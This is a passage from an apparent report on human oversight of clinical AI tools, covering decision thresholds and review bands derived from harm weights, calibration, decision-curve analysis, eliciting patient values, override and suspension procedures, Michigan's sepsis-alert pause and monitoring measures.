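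Interviews give more direct evidence. Some people Townsend and colleagues interviewed thought that oversight should depend on risk and that some decisions needed none. In *Perceptions and insights*, a study of AI-assisted psychiatric triage, patients supported using AI to direct people to care faster, but some wanted a human to control diagnosis and prescribing. In *Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer*, an interview study in Northern Ireland, members of the public were content to let clinicians choose the AI tools as long as a clinician oversaw them.

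These preferences could help a hospital sort tasks into broad groups, with little individual review for appointment scheduling and a clinician's approval for every prescription. They are much less useful for deciding the details of oversight within a group. Someone who wants clinicians to oversee AI could support having either one or two radiologists read a mammogram, since both include human review, and could support an alert threshold of either 60 or 65.

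To choose between alert thresholds, people need to know the drawbacks of each. Neither the Australian nor the UK juries voted on a choice like the one in the Yale data, where a lower threshold for the Epic index caught more deteriorations but flagged many more hospital stays. A jury could vote on such a choice if it had the hospital's own figures and heard from a nurse there which work the extra alerts would interrupt.

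## Turning value judgments into review thresholds

Most jurors would struggle to choose between alert thresholds of 60 and 65, because neither number describes anything they care about. They could more easily say how bad a missed deterioration is compared with an unnecessary intervention, and a statistician could then work out the threshold from their answer. The calculation uses four quantities:

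- *p*, the probability that the patient has the disease or will deteriorate
- *M*, the harm of a missed case
- *F*, the harm of an unnecessary intervention
- *R*, the cost of a review, including the care that staff would otherwise have given to someone else.

*M*, *F* and *R* need a common unit. The simplest is one unnecessary intervention, which makes *F* equal to 1. *M* should include only harm that a timely intervention would have prevented. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues point out in *The threshold model revisited* (2018) that the usual threshold model often does not apply when health outcomes are part of the definition of the disease. Deterioration is such a case, because a ward score predicts death or intensive care, which staff are trying to prevent. If the intervention prevents only half of these events, *M* is half the harm of the event.

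### The cutoff without review

Take a ward where the intervention is a move to a bed with continuous monitoring. If no one reviews the software's output, each patient either moves or stays. The expected harm of leaving a patient where she is equals *pM*, and the expected harm of moving her equals (1 − *p*)*F*. Moving her is better when

*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which gives *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

If the two errors are equally bad, the cutoff is 50%. If a missed case is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary move, the cutoff is 1/21, or about 4.8%. Clinicians often make this kind of judgment by intuition. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of a doctor who may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, but would want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

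### The band in which review is worthwhile

Now suppose a doctor can assess the patient at the bedside first, at a cost of *R*, and always reaches the right answer. Review is better than leaving the patient alone when *R* < *pM*, and better than moving her immediately when *R* < (1 − *p*)*F*. Both conditions hold when

*R*/*M* < *p* < 1 − *R*/*F*.

The review band is the range of disease probabilities in which a doctor reviews the case. Below it, disease is too unlikely to justify the doctor's time, and above it, disease is so likely that the hospital does better to intervene immediately.

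The band exists only if *R*/*M* is less than 1 − *R*/*F*, which rearranges to *R* < *MF*/(*M* + *F*). At the single cutoff, acting and waiting have the same expected harm, *MF*/(*M* + *F*), and a correct answer is most valuable. If *R* is greater than this expected harm, review is not worthwhile for any patient, and the hospital should use the single cutoff.

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives a similar pair of limits for diagnostic tests. A doctor withholds treatment below a "testing" threshold, treats without further tests above a "test-treatment" threshold, and tests only between the two. In the review band, the bedside assessment takes the place of the test.

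Chow had already worked on the same problem for machines that recognise patterns, such as printed characters. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for when such a system should decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives Chow's rule for two classes, under which the system declines when *p* lies between *c* and 1 − *c*, where *c* is the cost of declining. This is the review band with *M* and *F* both equal to 1 and *R* equal to *c*. If *c* is 0.2, the system declines when *p* is between 20% and 80%. Whether a probability is 88% or 96% makes no difference to the decision, since both are above the band.

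### One ward with different values

Suppose a committee starts with *M* = 20, *F* = 1 and *R* = 0.4, so that five reviews carry the same weight as two unnecessary moves. These numbers are invented, but they show how each group's concerns affect the rule.

| Values | Cutoff without review | Review band |
|---|---|---|
| *M* = 20, *R* = 0.4 | 4.8% | 2% to 60% |
| Patients set *M* at 40 | 2.4% | 1% to 60% |
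| Nurses show that *R* is 0.8 | 4.8% | 4% to 20% |
| Both changes | 2.4% | 2% to 20% |

If patients persuade the committee that a missed case is twice as bad as it had assumed, the lower edge falls to 1% and more low-risk patients see a doctor. The upper edge does not move, because it depends only on *R* and *F*. If nurses show that each review takes far more staff time than managers assumed, both edges move inwards.

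If both groups are right, the lower edge goes back to 2%, but patients between 20% and 60% would now move to a monitored bed without a doctor's assessment. A committee that argued only about the lower edge might miss this change.

### When the reviewer misses half of the cases

Doctors do not always reach the right answer, as the trials with planted errors showed. Suppose the reviewing doctor recognises only half of the true cases but never raises a false alarm. With *M* = 20 and *R* = 0.4, the expected harm after review is

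0.4 + ½ × 20*p* = 0.4 + 10*p*.

This is less than the harm of leaving the patient alone (20*p*) when *p* is above 4%, and less than the harm of moving her immediately (1 − *p*) when *p* is below about 5.5%. The band has shrunk from 2%–60% to about 4%–5.5%.

Immediately moving a patient with a probability of 10% has an expected harm of 0.9, compared with 1.4 for a review. The review is worse because the doctor would wrongly cancel the move for half of the patients who need it. Even if the doctor recognises 90% of true cases, review is justified only for probabilities between about 2.2% and 20%. If the doctor recognises fewer than 42% of true cases, review is not justified at any probability. A hospital therefore needs to measure how often its reviewers miss true cases before letting them cancel an intervention.

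The calculation treats the doctor's miss rate as fixed, which may be too pessimistic. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, shows that this assumption leads to too little testing when a test gives a range of results, because the best cutoff for a positive result depends on the patient's risk before the test. Similarly, a reviewer who knows that the software puts one patient's risk at 30% and another's at 3% can act on weaker signs in the first patient and so miss fewer high-risk cases.

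### Probabilities that mean what they say

These formulas take a probability as input, but many scores are not probabilities. A score of 65 on the Epic index does not mean a 65% risk; at Stanford, about a fifth of the alerts at that threshold were correct. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the condition occurs. For example, about 5 in 100 patients given a 5% probability should turn out to have it.

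Suppose the software reports half the true risk. A patient with a 3% risk appears as 1.5%, below the 2% review threshold, so no one reviews her. The ward would then be following a different rule from the one the committee set when it agreed on *M*, *F* and *R*. Calibration can also fail for one group while it looks good overall. If patients shown as 2% have a true risk of 1% in one group and 3% in another group of equal size, the average is correct but the probability is wrong for both groups.

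*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. Another approach is to measure how uncertain the probability itself is. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) does this for kidneys from deceased donors, which American organ organisations normally offer to patients in a fixed order. Nearly 30% of recovered kidneys never reach a patient, often because they deteriorate during the search. The software predicts whether someone will accept a kidney within the first 100 offers, and recommends skipping the normal order if that is unlikely.

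Pollack and colleagues gave a weight of 1 to the error of keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the normal order and a weight of β to the error of skipping the order unnecessarily. The cutoff is then 1/(1 + β), the same formula as before with different labels. For their main analysis they set β at 0.5, which gives a cutoff of two-thirds. The software makes a recommendation only if at least one of its two models has a 99% confidence interval entirely on one side of the cutoff and the other model does not contradict it. It made no recommendation for 6.5% of the 21,574 test kidneys and referred them for review.

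This rule selects cases differently from the review band. If the software estimates with high precision that a kidney has a 70% chance of early acceptance, it recommends the normal order, even though about three in ten such kidneys will not be accepted early. The review band also covers this uncertainty about the outcome, so a hospital could send a case to a person if its probability is inside the band or its confidence interval crosses an edge. The kidney study used past records and another machine-learning model in place of the human reviewer, so it does not show how well people would judge the cases that are hardest for the software.

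### When staff cannot review the whole band

A band of 2% to 60% may contain more patients than the doctors can see. The benefit of a perfect review is the smaller of *pM* and (1 − *p*)*F*, minus *R*. With the starting values, a review saves 0.5 units of harm for a patient at 10%, 0.3 for one at 30% and 0.2 for one at 3%. A short-staffed ward should therefore drop the reviews nearest the edges of the band first.

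Narrowing the review band to match staffing has the same effect as raising *R*. If doctors have time only for patients between 4% and 20%, the ward is acting as though *R* were 0.8, whatever its actual value. The hospital should record that patients between 2% and 4% miss a worthwhile review because of staffing. Otherwise, the narrower band could be mistaken for a clinical judgment that these patients do not need one.

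Narrowing the band also sends more patients straight to the intervention, which has its own capacity limits. In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, Singh, Shah and Vickers show how to calculate how much of a model's benefit a hospital can achieve with limited resources. In their intensive care example, the shortage of beds changes the best way to allocate them. They found that converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk recovers some of the lost benefit but makes each false alarm more harmful. A hospital can do this calculation before the model affects anyone's care.

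### Decision-curve analysis

Decision-curve analysis compares the results of using a model with the results of intervening on everyone or on no one. It counts the true cases that the model finds and subtracts its false alarms, after converting them to the same unit. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the formula as

net benefit = true positives/*n* − (false positives/*n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

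where *n* is the number of patients and *t* is the probability at which a person would choose to act. A man who would have a prostate biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer, but not below it, considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. In the notation used here, *t*/(1 − *t*) is *F*/*M*.

The hypothetical tool described earlier found 40 of the 50 true cases among 1,000 patients and raised 95 false alarms. Its net benefit depends on how harmful people judge a missed case to be. The table gives the figures per 1,000 patients, with *F* equal to 1.

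| Harm of a missed case | Intervene on no one | Follow the alerts | Intervene on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| *M* = 2 | 0 | −7.5 | −425 |
| *M* = 20 | 0 | 35.3 | 2.5 |
| *M* = 100 | 0 | 39.1 | 40.5 |

Following the alerts is best if *M* is between about 2.4 and 85.5. For this reason, *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) suggests reading the horizontal axis of a decision curve as "preference". A patient who puts *M* at 50 and a nurse who puts it at 5 can agree to use this tool, even if they would choose different cutoffs for a tool that gave probabilities.

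The same calculation can include the cost of review. With *M* = 20 and *R* = 0.4, a perfect review of all 135 alerts raises the net benefit from 35.3 to 37.3. If the reviewer misses half of the true cases, the net benefit falls to 17.3.

The method can also settle a choice between two models when each is better on a different measure of accuracy. *Decision curve analysis* describes two models for prostate cancer. One gave a patient with cancer a higher score than a patient without it 67% of the time, compared with 61% for the other, but its probabilities were less well calibrated. A doctor can't tell from either fact which model would lead to better decisions. However, the 2026 review *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* reports that few studies of machine-learning models in heart surgery include a decision-curve analysis.

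### Asking people for M, F and R

A hospital weighs missed cases against false alarms whenever it picks a threshold, even if no one discusses the weights. One common statistical choice, Youden's index, picks the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. This treats a missed case as 19 times as bad as a false alarm if 5% of patients have the condition, and 99 times as bad if 1% have it. The ratio depends only on how common the condition is, with no input from patients or nurses. *Predicting persistent fever in patients with cancer receiving antibiotics* uses the index only as a reference point and says that a clinical threshold should reflect the consequences of each error.

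Some developers let clinicians choose the alert threshold. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes a programme called PREDICT that shows the clinical team how many alerts each threshold would produce, how many would be correct and how many cases it would catch. The team then chooses a threshold based on performance and the workload staff can manage. Patients could use the same figures, but they would need help to say what they value.

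Asking people for a percentage works badly. In *Responses to provision of personalised cancer risk information*, members of the public were asked what would count as a high risk of cancer. Their answers ranged from 0.5% to 60%, and over half were unclear about why they had chosen their number. Asking whether people would want a test has a different problem. In *Using willingness-to-pay to establish patient preferences for cancer testing in primary care*, 87% chose testing at a 1% risk of cancer and 89% at a 10% risk. Most of them may think a missed cancer is at least 99 times as bad as an unnecessary test, or they may have paid little attention to the probability.

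Asking about numbers of people is better than asking about percentages. *Determinants of Physicians' Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm* asked GPs how many urgent referrals of patients without cancer they would accept for each cancer found. An answer of 20 suggests that *M* is about 20 times *F*, provided the question is about the next cancer found and not the average. In the Yale data, the Epic index at a threshold of 41 raised roughly 8 false alarms for each deterioration it caught, but lowering the threshold from 54 to 41 added roughly 17 false alarms for each additional deterioration caught. Someone who would accept at most 10 should therefore reject the lower threshold, even though its average of 8 is within their limit.

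A committee could collect the values in five steps:

1. Describe a missed case, an unnecessary intervention and a review in plain words, with accounts from people who have experienced them.
2. Ask each member privately how many extra unnecessary interventions she would accept to prevent one more missed case. With *F* set at 1, her answer is *M*.
3. Have nurses and doctors time a sample of reviews and note what work each one displaced. Members then say how many reviews are as costly as one unnecessary intervention. If the answer is 2.5, *R* is 0.4.
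4. Discuss the differences, let members revise their answers privately, and record each person's final values, group and reasons.
5. Calculate the band for every set of values and count how many of last year's patients each rule would have treated differently.

The last step is to check whether a disagreement affects enough patients to matter. If patients want a lower edge of 1% and managers want 2%, but only three patients a month fall between them, the hospital can review all three. If 300 do, the committee has to choose between the two. *The impact of changing risk thresholds* (Moore, Price and colleagues, 2021) similarly used English patient records to study how many people would qualify for urgent cancer investigation at thresholds of 1%, 2% and 3%.

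### Averages that hide a harmed minority

People given the same facts can still want different things. In *Patient Preference Distribution for Use of Statin Therapy*, Brodney, Valentine and colleagues (2021) gave 304 adults personalised information about the benefits and harms of statins. In every group with a ten-year risk of heart disease or stroke below 20%, no more than 51% wanted the drug. They found no threshold that would justify a standard rule for or against it. Patients can decide about statins individually, but a ward alert needs one rule that covers everyone.

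A committee can combine its members' answers by averaging them, but the result depends on which quantity it averages. If one member sets *M* at 10 and another at 40, with *R* at 0.4 for both, their lower edges are 4% and 1%, which average 2.5%. Averaging *M* first gives 25 and a lower edge of 1.6%.

An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose that one patient in ten has dementia, and that an unnecessary move at night causes these patients confusion and falls, making it five times as harmful for them as for others. The average *F* is 1.4, which puts the upper edge of the band at about 71%. Calculated separately, the edge is 60% for patients without dementia and 92% for those with it. If the average is used, a patient with dementia and an 80% risk is moved without a review, even though her expected harm is 1.0 from the move and 0.4 from a review. Using the median would be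 worse, because *F* would be 1 however much the move harmed patients with dementia.

The committee can find such problems by calculating the expected harm for each group under the proposed rule. Here it could raise the upper edge for patients with dementia, which would add only a few reviews. If it decides against a separate rule, it should record who will bear the extra harm and why.

### Weighting the criteria for lung transplants

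The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which manages organ allocation in the United States, has asked patients and professionals to set clinical weights on a larger scale. Its lung allocation score is a points formula, not an AI tool, but the problem is similar because its weights determine who gets help first. *Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Alcorn, 2020) describes an online exercise in which 196 people compared six criteria in pairs. For each pair, they said which criterion should count for more and by how much, on a scale from 1 to 9. Software turned the answers into percentage weights. Participants who finished in one session took eight minutes on average.

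Staff from transplant hospitals made up 44% of participants and patients 31%, so a simple average would have favoured the hospitals' views. Alcorn therefore also gave the six participant groups equal weight. The table compares those results with the OPTN lung committee's final weights, which OPTN (2021) published in rounded form.

| Criterion | Participants, groups weighted equally | Committee's final weights |
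|---|---|---|
| Urgency on the waiting list | 18% | 29% |
| Survival after transplant | 19% | 13% |
| Being under 18 | 22% | 31% |
| Biology that makes a match harder to find | 18% | 17% |
| Having been a living donor | 11% | 4% |
| Efficient placement of the organ | 10% | 6% |

Equal weighting still hid disagreements. Staff at organ recovery organisations ranked past living donors first, while every other group ranked them last or second to last. The patients were also not nationally representative. According to OPTN's *Lung Transplantation Committee Meeting Summary* (2020), many came from around Washington, D.C., where a committee member had encouraged them to take part.

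OPTN staff asked committee members to compare their own answers with the community's, and sometimes to explain the strengths of a view they did not share. Members could also change the weights in a software tool and see which patients moved up or down the list. They sought agreement only on which sets of weights to simulate, not unanimity. They requested four sets, including one that counted urgency and survival equally and one that raised the weight on efficient placement to 40%.

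The committee consulted the participants but kept the power to decide. Between its earlier and final exercises, the weight it gave to biology rose from 10% to 17%, close to the participants' figure, but the weight it gave to urgency moved slightly further from theirs. The participants may have influenced the committee, but the weights alone are not enough to establish this.

The new system began in March 2023 and soon put patients with blood type O at a disadvantage because of a simulation error, not a value judgment. These patients can receive lungs only from type O donors, but the simulation had let them receive lungs from any donor, so it predicted that they would get more transplants. *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (Lyden, Valapour and colleagues, 2025) reports that the OPTN raised the points for type O from 0.455 to 5 out of 100 that September.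 The transplant rate for these patients then rose by 29%. A drawback of the change was that the typical distance between donor and transplant hospitals grew from 379 to 417 nautical miles, according to *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase* from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network.

Lyden and colleagues estimate that using the corrected points from the start would have left the total number of deaths on the waiting list at about 105, with four or five fewer among type O patients and about four more among type A. Type O patients made up almost half of the list, yet a count of total deaths would not have shown that they were worse off. The OPTN noticed because its three-month monitoring report counted transplants by blood type, and type O transplants had fallen from 308 to 276.

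## Overriding the AI, stopping it and revising the rules

The OPTN could correct its blood-type error because it had both the monitoring data and the authority to change the formula. A hospital that has agreed on an alert threshold also needs both, since its patients, software and staff will change after the rule takes effect. It also needs a way to deal with a single wrong output immediately, because a quarterly report would come too late.

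### From one scan to the whole tool

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene, then monitor the effects. The loop runs at three levels. One of the paper's examples is software that looks for bleeding on CT scans of the head.

| Level | Who acts | What they monitor | What they can do |
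|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The radiologist reading the scan | One patient's scan and the software's output, continuously | Ignore or override the output, or get a second opinion |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers | Alert rates, clusters of overrides and incident reports, weekly or monthly and after an incident | Restrict or suspend the software, or require retraining |
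| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators and accreditation bodies | Audits, reports of harm and negligence claims, at set intervals and after a serious incident | Require retraining, restrict use or withdraw certification |

Suppose a radiologist finds a small bleed on a scan that the software marked as clear. She overrides the output, writes a correct report and calls the neurosurgeons. Her override may still come late, because the software moves suspicious scans to the front of the queue and did not move this one. The override also does not help the next patient with a similar bleed unless she reports the error.

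Her report goes to a senior radiologist, who finds four similar reports, all involving a scanner the hospital installed last month. In Gaube and colleagues' example, a radiology governance committee responds to a pattern of errors by limiting the AI to certain patient groups. The clinical lead then suspends it for the affected uses, informs the digital health team and reports the problem to the vendor. Here, the lead could switch the software off only for the new scanner.

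If the errors affect every scanner, an institutional body such as the hospital's AI committee has to consider suspending the software everywhere or withdrawing it permanently. Gaube and colleagues give the power to suspend to the whole systemic level, but a hospital should name one person or body, because each member of a long list may wait for another to act. They identified this risk when describing a hiring system that two people were formally responsible for overseeing. Their framework came out of a 2025 research seminar, and the CT example illustrates it but does not test it in a hospital.

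A committee that meets once a month cannot suspend faulty software immediately, so the intervention rule could let one named person on each shift do so and require the committee to confirm or reverse the decision within two working days. Mistaken suspensions would become more common. They would do little harm where staff can easily return to their old way of working, but more where the hospital has cut staff because it relies on the software.

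### When the clinician and the AI disagree

A clinician can override an AI's output only after deciding that her own view is better. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, find three approaches to this decision in the literature. The first is to defer to the AI, partly because its developers probably trained and tested it on the judgments of several experts. The second is to let the clinician overrule it, for instance when she cannot verify its output. The third is to ask another doctor.

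They apply these approaches to an invented case. A 75-year-old with a history of gut bleeding has a small clot in a minor artery of the lung. The AI, which performs about as well as clinicians, recommends a full dose of blood thinners. An experienced doctor would rather give no drug and watch the patient closely. Untreated clots in the lung can kill up to 30% of patients, but very small ones may not need treatment, and guidelines leave the choice open. The patient has had bad experiences with blood thinners and worries about taking them again.

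Pozzi and colleagues argue that none of the approaches deals with this case satisfactorily. The AI can compare the patient with many similar patients and may find a pattern that the doctor overlooked. The doctor has heard the patient's worries, which the software may have no way to record. Either could be wrong, or both could be partly right. Pozzi and colleagues want clinicians to work out what kind of disagreement they have before choosing how to handle it, and they think some disagreements are valuable and don't have to be settled in favor of either side.

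This advice suits decisions about treatment, where a second doctor cannot say how much risk of bleeding the patient should accept. It is less helpful for the head scan, because the patient either has a bleed or does not, and someone must act quickly. In such cases, the disagreement itself is evidence. Suppose 100 of 1,000 scans show a bleed. The software detects 90% of bleeds and wrongly flags 10% of the other scans. The radiologist also detects 90% of bleeds but wrongly reports one on only 5% of the other scans. If their errors are independent, they will disagree as follows:

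| Disagreement | Number of scans | Scans with a bleed |
|---|---|---|
| The software flags a bleed and the radiologist sees none | About 95 | 9 (about 10%) |
| The radiologist sees a bleed and the software flags none | About 50 | 9 (about 18%) |

A hospital that always followed the radiologist, or always followed the software, would miss the nine bleeds that only the other found. If a missed bleed is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary intervention, the cutoff for acting is a 4.8% chance of a bleed, so a 10% chance is too high to dismiss without another look. These calculations change if the radiologist sees the software's answer before reading the scan, because their errors are then no longer independent.

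A hospital could write the following procedure into its rule:

1. Check for a simple cause, such as a blurred image, a missing test result or the wrong patient's record.
2. If the dispute is about a fact, ask a second reader who has seen neither answer. Until she replies, take the step that would do the least harm if it proved wrong.
3. If the dispute is about treatment, explain the options to the patient, including the one the AI recommended if it is reasonable.
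4. If there is no time for any of this, the treating clinician decides and records why, and the department checks the outcome later.

### How a patient can have a decision reconsidered

Patients may also disagree with the AI, or with a doctor who followed it. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* proposes that patients should be able to challenge a consequential decision, have a person properly reconsider it and receive a documented answer. If that doesn't resolve the concern, someone outside the team that deployed the AI should review it. Liu and Liu also want patients to be able to find out who is answerable for the decision and to get a remedy if it caused avoidable harm.

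Ward staff have to reconsider a case quickly. Suppose a man tells a nurse that his mother is confused and not herself, but her deterioration score is only 40. A doctor who just repeats that the score is low has not reconsidered the case. The rule could require a named clinician to examine the mother within 30 minutes, with authority to order tests or move her to intensive care whatever the score. The clinician would then tell the son what they had decided and why. If he was still worried, he could call the rapid response team himself.

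A patient who challenges her place in a queue for a specialist can usually wait longer for an answer, so a written reply within a few days might be enough. But she may have fewer ways to avoid the AI. Liu and Liu point out that a patient can decline an AI tool during an appointment and still be in a referral queue that AI manages.

These rights do not help people who do not know that software was involved. Liu and Liu suggest a public record of each consequential tool that gives its purpose, its vendor, the person accountable for it and the way to challenge its decisions. A hospital could put the same information on a notice beside the bed, where relatives are more likely to see it. The hospital should also count how many challenges it receives and how many change the decision. If none of 50 challenges changes a decision, someone from outside the hospital should read some of the files.

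### Michigan's sepsis alert in April 2020

Epic, which makes the deterioration index, also sells a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021), the University of Michigan paused the model's alerts three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, following reports from nurses that there were too many.

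Wong and colleagues then counted the alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's. They used an alert threshold of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week, relative to the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| First case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
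| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the third week before the onset of COVID-19 and the third week after it, the number of alerts rose by 43% although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* gives two possible reasons. Hospitals had cancelled elective operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. The model may also have become less reliable because the new patients differed from those in its training data, which is a form of drift.

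The loss of healthier patients cannot explain the whole rise. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would have been a share of 14%, well below the actual 21%. The hospitals must therefore have admitted more patients of the kind that triggers alerts, or the model must have begun to flag patients it would not have flagged before.

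It is less clear that the extra alerts were false. Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* attributes the shutdown to false alerts and explains that COVID-19 had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. But Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy. They argue that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when a hospital is short of staff, and that many hospitals' sepsis procedures assume a bacterial infection. So Michigan could have had good reason to pause the alerts even if they were correct.

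The nurses noticed the problem, but the study does not identify who ordered the pause. Digital Health Insights attributes the decision to the university's governing committee for clinical AI. That is plausible, since the university had a Clinical Intelligence Committee, headed by Karandeep Singh, one of the study's authors. However, the article also conflates the shutdown with a separate study of patients from before the pandemic, so it is weak evidence of who made the decision.

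Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* describes that separate study, which covered patients admitted to Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. At the same threshold of 6, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and missed cases produce no alert for nurses to report. The model flagged 18% of all patients. Since 7% of hospital stays involved sepsis, only about one in eight flagged patients had it.

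The 24-hospital figures also allow a rough test of a review trigger. In the eight weeks before the first case, the hospitals averaged about 920 alerts a day, and 9% of patients had one. If a review began when a weekly figure was 25% above its average, the number of alerts would have triggered one three weeks after the first case, about when Michigan acted. The share of patients with an alert would have triggered one a week earlier, because the fall in patient numbers limited the rise in the number of alerts. The share would have given the earlier warning at any margin between 10% and 50%. This test uses hindsight and pooled data, and one hospital's figures would vary more from week to week.

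### A review that outsiders can demand

Michigan's nurses had to persuade someone to act. Liu and Liu propose a stronger arrangement called conditional reviewability. When a hospital approves a tool, it would have to define at least one event that can start a formal review and name someone outside the deploying team who can invoke it, such as a patient body, the clinical safety office, an ethics committee or an independent reviewer. The approval should also state what evidence the outsider needs and whether the review can continue, modify, restrict, suspend or withdraw the tool.

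An outsider is useful because the deploying team may be slow to question its own work. Its members chose the tool, may have promised savings from it and often control the data that would reveal a fault. An outsider without access to those data would have a right that she could rarely use, so the hospital should send her the monitoring results automatically.

Unlike a body with delegated power to pause a tool, the outsider can only make the hospital reconsider and cannot dictate the result.

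Choosing when to trigger a review of the alert involves the same trade-off as the alert itself, between false alarms and missed problems. Suppose a hospital has 20 deteriorations a month, the alert normally catches 80% of them, and the safety office can demand a review after any month in which it catches fewer than 70%. The figure will fall below 70% by chance in about 9% of months, so the office would demand roughly one needless review a year. If the alert's true sensitivity fell to 60%, the office could demand a review in about three months out of four. A lower threshold would lead to fewer needless reviews but leave more patients exposed to a failing tool.

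Liu and Liu suggest three indicators for researchers to evaluate:

- Authorisation coverage is the share of consequential tools with documented evidence that people can find out about the tool, that affected parties contributed before the hospital fixed its terms, and that an outsider can invoke a review.
- Time to affected-party input runs from the formal start of considering a tool to the first structured contribution from an affected group.
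- The invocable review trigger rate is the share of consequential tools with a trigger that a named outsider can use.

If a hospital has 20 such tools, 15 with an outside trigger and 6 that meet all three conditions, its trigger rate is 75% and its authorisation coverage is 30%. The hospital could raise both figures by changing only its paperwork, so Liu and Liu want researchers to examine what reviews led to and how quickly. They also warn against combining the indicators into one score. Nobody has yet tested whether hospitals with better figures make better decisions.

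### Rights to secure from the vendor

An outside trigger achieves little if the vendor controls the evidence and the off switch. Liu and Liu advise hospitals to negotiate the following before they sign a contract:

- notice of changes that affect the tool's performance or its approved use
- access to version histories, audit logs, validation results and results for patient subgroups
- duties and deadlines for investigating and correcting faults
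- audits by qualified independent reviewers
- the right and the technical means to pause, restrict or disable the tool
- a return to the previous version where feasible
- the right to end the contract and move to another service if the vendor cannot meet essential conditions.

These are proposals, and the law does not generally give hospitals such rights. A small clinic may have little bargaining power, so Liu and Liu suggest shared contract templates and pooled expertise. They accept that a vendor may keep its source code private and that urgent security updates need a faster process. If a hospital cannot get the terms it needs for a review, they advise recording the gap and restricting or declining the proposed use.

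Notice of updates matters because an update can improve a tool on average but make it worse for some patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends that hospitals treat each update as a formal change, with validation criteria set beforehand and a way to return to the previous version. Researchers at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden have developed a framework, AEGIS, for deciding on new versions of a model. According to Newsbeast's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στα νοσοκομεία*, a Greek news report from October 2026, AEGIS leads to one of four decisions: approve the new version, approve it with conditions, refer it for clinical review or reject it. A separate alarm can prompt closer scrutiny of the version already in use.

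### What to monitor

A hospital needs several measures, because each has a weakness that another can help to expose.

| Measure | Where the figure comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cases | Deaths, cardiac arrests and transfers to intensive care with no earlier alert | Serious events are rare, so a change takes months to show |
| False alarms | Alerts that no deterioration followed | A patient whom staff rescued in time also counts as a false alarm |
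| Review time | Time between opening an output and deciding on it | A screen that someone left open looks like careful review |
| Overrides | Decisions against the output | A low rate has more than one explanation |
| Correction of known AI errors | Cases in which an audit found the AI wrong | Auditors may make the same mistakes as reviewers |
| Subgroup results | Each measure by age, sex, ethnicity, language, ward and device | Small groups give unstable figures |
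| Complaints | Patients, carers and staff | People who do not know about the AI cannot complain about it |

False-alarm counts are especially unreliable for deterioration alerts. If an alert prompts a huddle that prevents a cardiac arrest, the record shows an alert and no arrest, so a very effective alert could appear to be wrong most of the time. Clinicians can partly correct for this by reading a sample of the records and judging whether each patient needed help when the alert arrived.

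Measuring a tool's sensitivity in subgroups takes longer. If one patient in ten belongs to a minority group, a hospital with 20 deteriorations a month will see about 24 a year in that group. Even after a year, an estimated sensitivity of 60% would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Hospitals that use the same tool could pool their results, although this might hide a fault that affects only one hospital.

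### The same override rate on two wards

The override rate depends on how often the AI is wrong and on how often reviewers notice. Managers may take a low rate as a sign that the AI is working well, but the rate can also be low because reviewers are missing errors.

| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors | 30 | 200 |
| Errors that reviewers corrected | 30 | 30 |
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
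| Errors left after review | 0 | 170 |

Ward A has a good AI and alert reviewers, while reviewers on Ward B accept 85% of the AI's mistakes. To tell the wards apart, the hospital can have independent clinicians check a random sample of the outputs that reviewers accepted. In 100 accepted outputs from each ward, the clinicians would expect to find no errors on Ward A and about 18 on Ward B. The hospital can also test reviewers on old cases in which it knows the AI was wrong, which puts no current patient at risk.

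A rise in overrides is hard to interpret, because the AI may have got worse or staff may have lost confidence in it after one bad case. The clinical lead should read some of the overridden cases before changing anything.

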